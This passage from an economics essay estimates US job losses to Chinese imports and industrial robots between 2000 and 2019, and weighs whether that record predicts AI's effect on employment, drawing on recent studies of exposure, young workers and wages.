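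Low interest rates also fed the housing boom, which hid nearly all of the factory losses until 2007. Construction jobs suited the men who had lost factory jobs. Part of this offset was temporary, so comparing 2000 with 2007 understates the damage. Abraham and Kearney argue that the China effect would probably have been smaller if another industry that needed similar workers had been growing strongly, or if people had been as willing to move for work as in earlier decades.

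After 2008 the Fed could no longer offset these losses by cutting interest rates, because its rate was already almost zero. Laid-off factory workers were competing with millions of others for jobs. American industries that had faced the most Chinese competition between 1999 and 2007 kept cutting jobs faster than other industries through 2011, even though imports were no longer growing fastest in those industries. Some of the loss that Acemoglu and colleagues measured for 2011 may therefore reflect the slump as much as China, since more of those workers would have found jobs without the slump.

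Payrolls shrank by 7.7 million jobs during the slump between 2007 and 2010, about three times the highest of the main estimates of jobs lost to imports. Mishel and Bivens are right that weak demand did more damage in those years than trade or robots. But weak demand also made the damage from trade and robots worse, so nobody can simply add up the separate losses.

By 2019 employers were competing for workers again. Someone who had lost a job to imports in 2003 had a far better chance of being employed in 2019 than in 2011, so the job loss from imports in 2019 should be smaller than the 2011 estimates.

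### A range for 2019

The upper estimate of jobs lost to Chinese imports is 2.4 million by 2011, which assumes that the rest of the country gained nothing. A lower estimate assumes that national gains offset about half of the local losses, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of robots. That gives 1.2 million, close to the 1.27 million that Acemoglu and colleagues got from their stricter comparison of industries. The analogy with robots is loose, because Chinese goods and robot-made cars differ in who buys them and where the profits go.

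Those figures then need updating to 2019. In the study that followed individual workers, the gap in employment rates between more and less exposed zones narrowed by a little over a quarter, from 1.36 percentage points in 2010 to 0.98 in 2019. Reducing the 2011 figures by the same proportion gives a loss of 0.9 to 1.7 million jobs. The loss from robots is 0.3 to 0.7 million, depending on whether those installed after the late 2000s eliminated any jobs.

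| | Low (millions) | High (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Industrial robots | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The total, between 0.5% and 0.9% of American adults, is large compared with the shortfall of 1.9 million prime-age workers relative to 2000, but small compared with the 158.6 million people employed in late 2019.

The national total depends mostly on how many new jobs offset the local losses. If Wang and co-authors are right about the gains from cheaper parts, imports caused no net job loss and may have added jobs. If there was no offset, the effect didn't fade, and each robot eliminated 5.6 jobs, the loss is about 3.5 million, which is Abraham and Kearney's total. A loss below 1 million seems more likely than one above 3 million, because cheaper goods must have created some work and the labour market was strong in 2019. A rise of half a percentage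 point in the employment rate, shared by all areas, would cancel a loss of 1 million, and no study of local labour markets could detect it.

The range leaves out offshored office work, for which nobody has a national estimate. The shortfall of up to 740,000 jobs in the occupations Blinder rated easiest to move offshore cannot be used as one, because many of the people who would have held those jobs had other work.

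## Whether the record carries over to AI

Andreessen and his a16z colleague George argue that both scares ended in record employment because cheaper goods created work elsewhere. They expect the same from AI, which they see as the latest labour-saving technology.

Their account of the past is mostly right about the national job total, though it omits a loss of perhaps 1 to 2.5 million jobs. For the prediction to hold, AI must also resemble the earlier shocks in whatever made them bearable. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduce the wider dispute to two questions: how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly the economy creates new jobs. The years from 2000 to 2019 provide evidence only about job creation.

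### Reasons to expect the same again

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, cites the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that automation would bring a 15-hour working week. Instead, people wanted more things as they got richer. This is good evidence that people will keep spending, but new wants create jobs only if people do the work of meeting them.

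Earlier technology forecasts also predicted much faster change than occurred. Lee (2023), in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, recalls that in 2011 Andreessen said software was "eating the world" and named health care and education as ripe for disruption. Twelve years later, most people still used the same schools and hospitals. Lee thinks technologists underrate how much of the economy consists of physical goods and personal services. But most economists made the opposite mistake about China, underestimating its effect on factory towns. The forecasting record is therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions about AI, whether reassuring or alarming.

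The best argument for optimism is that tasks machines cannot do become more valuable. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and Lee notes that the number of tellers changed little between 1980 and 2010. To see how far this can go, suppose AI does a share $s$ of the work in an occupation at almost no cost. Each worker can then produce $1/(1-s)$ times as much. With the elasticity of demand $\varepsilon$ from the chair example, employment changes by a factor of

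$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\varepsilon-1}$$

For an occupation that starts with 100 workers, the formula gives:

| Share of the work AI does | Workers if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Workers if $\varepsilon = 1$ | Workers if $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even 90% automation can raise employment if demand is elastic enough, but full automation leaves no jobs however elastic demand is. For pay to hold up, the remaining work must also be something few people can do. In an interview with Gardels in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, Autor worries that displaced workers would crowd into jobs such as cleaning and food service, which AI may leave to people but almost anyone can do, and push pay down.

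### How AI differs from outsourcing and robots

Two episodes are a small sample. If every wave of labour-saving technology had a 30% chance of causing mass unemployment, two harmless waves in a row would still happen about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). Ten in a row would happen only 3% of the time, so George's longer list, which includes farm machinery and electricity, is better evidence. That evidence applies to AI only if AI is similar to the technologies on the list.

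The robot shock was small, adding about one industrial robot per thousand workers by 2007, mostly in a few industries. AI could affect far more people. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, estimates that on its broadest definition of exposure, 27% of workers are in occupations where AI could at least halve the time needed for half or more of the tasks. Only 5% of workers, about 6 million people, were in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports.

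Today 27% of workers would be about 43 million people, seven times as many. EIG cites estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs, so the same rate of loss would mean 7 to 14 million. Seven million is close to the fall in payrolls during the Great Recession. But nobody knows whether exposure to AI is as likely to lead to job loss as exposure to imports, and less than 1% of workers are exposed on EIG's narrowest definition, which requires that AI can do 90% of a worker's tasks.

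AI also improves much faster than robots spread. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a coding test on which AI systems solved 4.4% of problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. It also cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work whose tasks take people seven hours on average. The best systems matched or beat up to 47% of professionals on it in 2025. By May 2026, expert judges preferred the AI's work 83% of the time on a set of 220 of these tasks, according to Lichtenberg. AI did much worse on longer projects. In March 2026, the best systems completed only 2.5% of a set of multi-day freelance jobs to a human standard, but that result is almost nine months old and may be out of date.

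AI can now do some office work that takes years of training. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what a staff of 35 did when Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

A technology can be capable of doing a job without replacing the people who do it. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics*, cite research showing that AI can do about half of the tasks open to language models at least as well as an average worker, yet only 11% of S&P 500 companies have integrated it deeply. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, warns against using robots as a guide to AI, because a robot can work in only one place at a time while many users can share the same software. EIG replies that large-scale use of AI requires data centres, which take time to build.

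The biggest difference is that AI may also be able to do the new work that automation creates. A welding robot cannot nurse patients or keep accounts, so people got the jobs that cheaper cars created elsewhere. If cheaper production creates enough new work for 100 people, 95 of those jobs go to people when machines can do 5% of the work, but only 20 do when machines can do 80%. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks that if AI reaches general human ability, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". The 2000–2019 record doesn't test that claim, because no machine of those years came close to general human ability.

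Lee expected physical work to remain a refuge because robots could not do what a plumber does. Sartor and colleagues find that robots controlled by modern AI could eventually affect jobs in construction, trucking and farming, where pay and education are lower than in the office jobs exposed to language models. They treat this as an upper limit on what robots could affect, so physical work is still a refuge but may not remain one.

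### Is the China shock a better guide?

Some writers expect AI to repeat the China shock, with fast, concentrated job losses inside a growing economy. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, predicts a "wired belt" of declining office cities to match the Rust Belt. By his index, 9.3 million American jobs are vulnerable, according to *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026). The losses would be heaviest in 14 knowledge-intensive metropolitan areas, including San Jose, Seattle and Boston. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* makes the same comparison and urges the government to train workers before the losses arrive.

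Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, makes the same comparison but finds it reassuring. In *'The gains will be substantial'* (Rogelberg 2026), he argues that unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization and that cheap Chinese parts made American factories more productive. AEI's *Expect an AI shock to change the job market not destroy it* similarly accepts that exposed towns suffered but rejects using the China shock to judge national employment. Chakravorti is looking at the towns, while Slok and AEI are looking at the country. Exposed towns can suffer while national unemployment stays low, as happened after 2000.

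Autor, who helped coin the term "China shock", doesn't expect AI to cause a repeat. Chinese competition wiped out whole industries in particular towns, whereas AI changes tasks across the country, and many firms will welcome it because it cuts their costs. Autor still expects AI to displace workers. Autor told Gardels that millions of clerical jobs have already gone, but "there is no clerical capital of America" where people could see them disappear.

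EIG's figures support Autor on geography. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. The workers also differ in education. In a podcast for EIG (2026), Adam Ozimek, who had earlier tested Blinder's list, said that about 60% of the workers most exposed to Chinese imports had no more than a high-school education. Only 17% of workers exposed to AI, on the broadest definition, have that little education, and most have a degree. Low-paid workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost about 1.2 years of earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

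Well-paid factory workers escaped the damage from Chinese imports by moving to firms and industries that the imports did not threaten. This is the best evidence that AI will do less lasting damage, but exposure to AI rises with education, so the jobs that educated workers used to move into are often exposed too.

A diffuse shock should at least be easier for the Federal Reserve to offset, EIG argues, because lower interest rates raise spending everywhere. But Fed governor Lisa Cook has warned that AI could raise unemployment even while growth stays strong, and that the Fed might be unable to respond (Curran 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). With inflation at 3.7% in late 2026, rate cuts would also be harder to justify.

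### What AI has done to employment so far

National statistics show no wave of unemployment caused by AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises work with Yale's Budget Lab that found the mix of occupations broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Yale's October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Lichtenberg cites an Atlanta Fed paper in which more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years.

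Young workers are the main exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents the latest update of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' analysis of payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed work, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

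The 19% is a relative effect, like the gap between two towns. The same figure would result if young people's jobs in exposed occupations fell by 19% while their jobs in other occupations held steady, or if their exposed jobs held steady while their other jobs grew by 23%. The number of young people in work would fall only in the first case.

Most of the change came from reduced hiring, as it did in American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition and in German areas with many robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the losses mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for higher interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI is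 the cause.

Evidence from other researchers is mixed:

- Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily was no different from employment elsewhere.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.
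- Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment.

The first two findings are compatible with the Stanford gap. A graduate who cannot get a programming job may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in the exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The wage result is harder to reconcile with Slok's optimism, and with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found an effect on jobs but little change in base pay. The wage effect was largest among the lowest earners, who had unusually big raises after the pandemic, so part of it may reflect the end of those raises.

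Low unemployment is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because the rate can fall even as employers cut jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 while unemployment fell, because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Hourly pay rose by 3% and prices by 3.7%, so real wages were falling. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. Retirement and lower immigration could also shrink the labour force, so these figures cannot isolate AI's effect.

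### What to watch

The three views predict different things over the next several years.

| Measure | The economy absorbs AI | Concentrated losses, as with China | Machines do the new work too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-age employment rate (80.7% in 2024) | Steady or rising | Steady overall, falling for some groups | Falling even in good years |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | The 19% gap closes | They are still behind in their thirties | The gap spreads to older workers and other occupations |
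| Real wages | Rise with productivity | Rise on average, fall in exposed occupations | Lag far behind output |
| Rehiring after a layoff | Within months, at similar pay | Slow, and at lower pay | Slow everywhere, with few openings |

How much we can learn from the other measures depends on productivity growth. If output per hour keeps growing at about its long-run rate of 2.1% a year, steady employment will mostly show that AI has not yet replaced many workers, as in the 2010s. If productivity grows by more than 3% a year and the prime-age employment rate holds steady for several years, that would be much better evidence for Andreessen's view than anything that happened in 2019. Fast productivity growth with falling prime-age employment would count heavily against his view, unless a recession or weak spending explained the fall.
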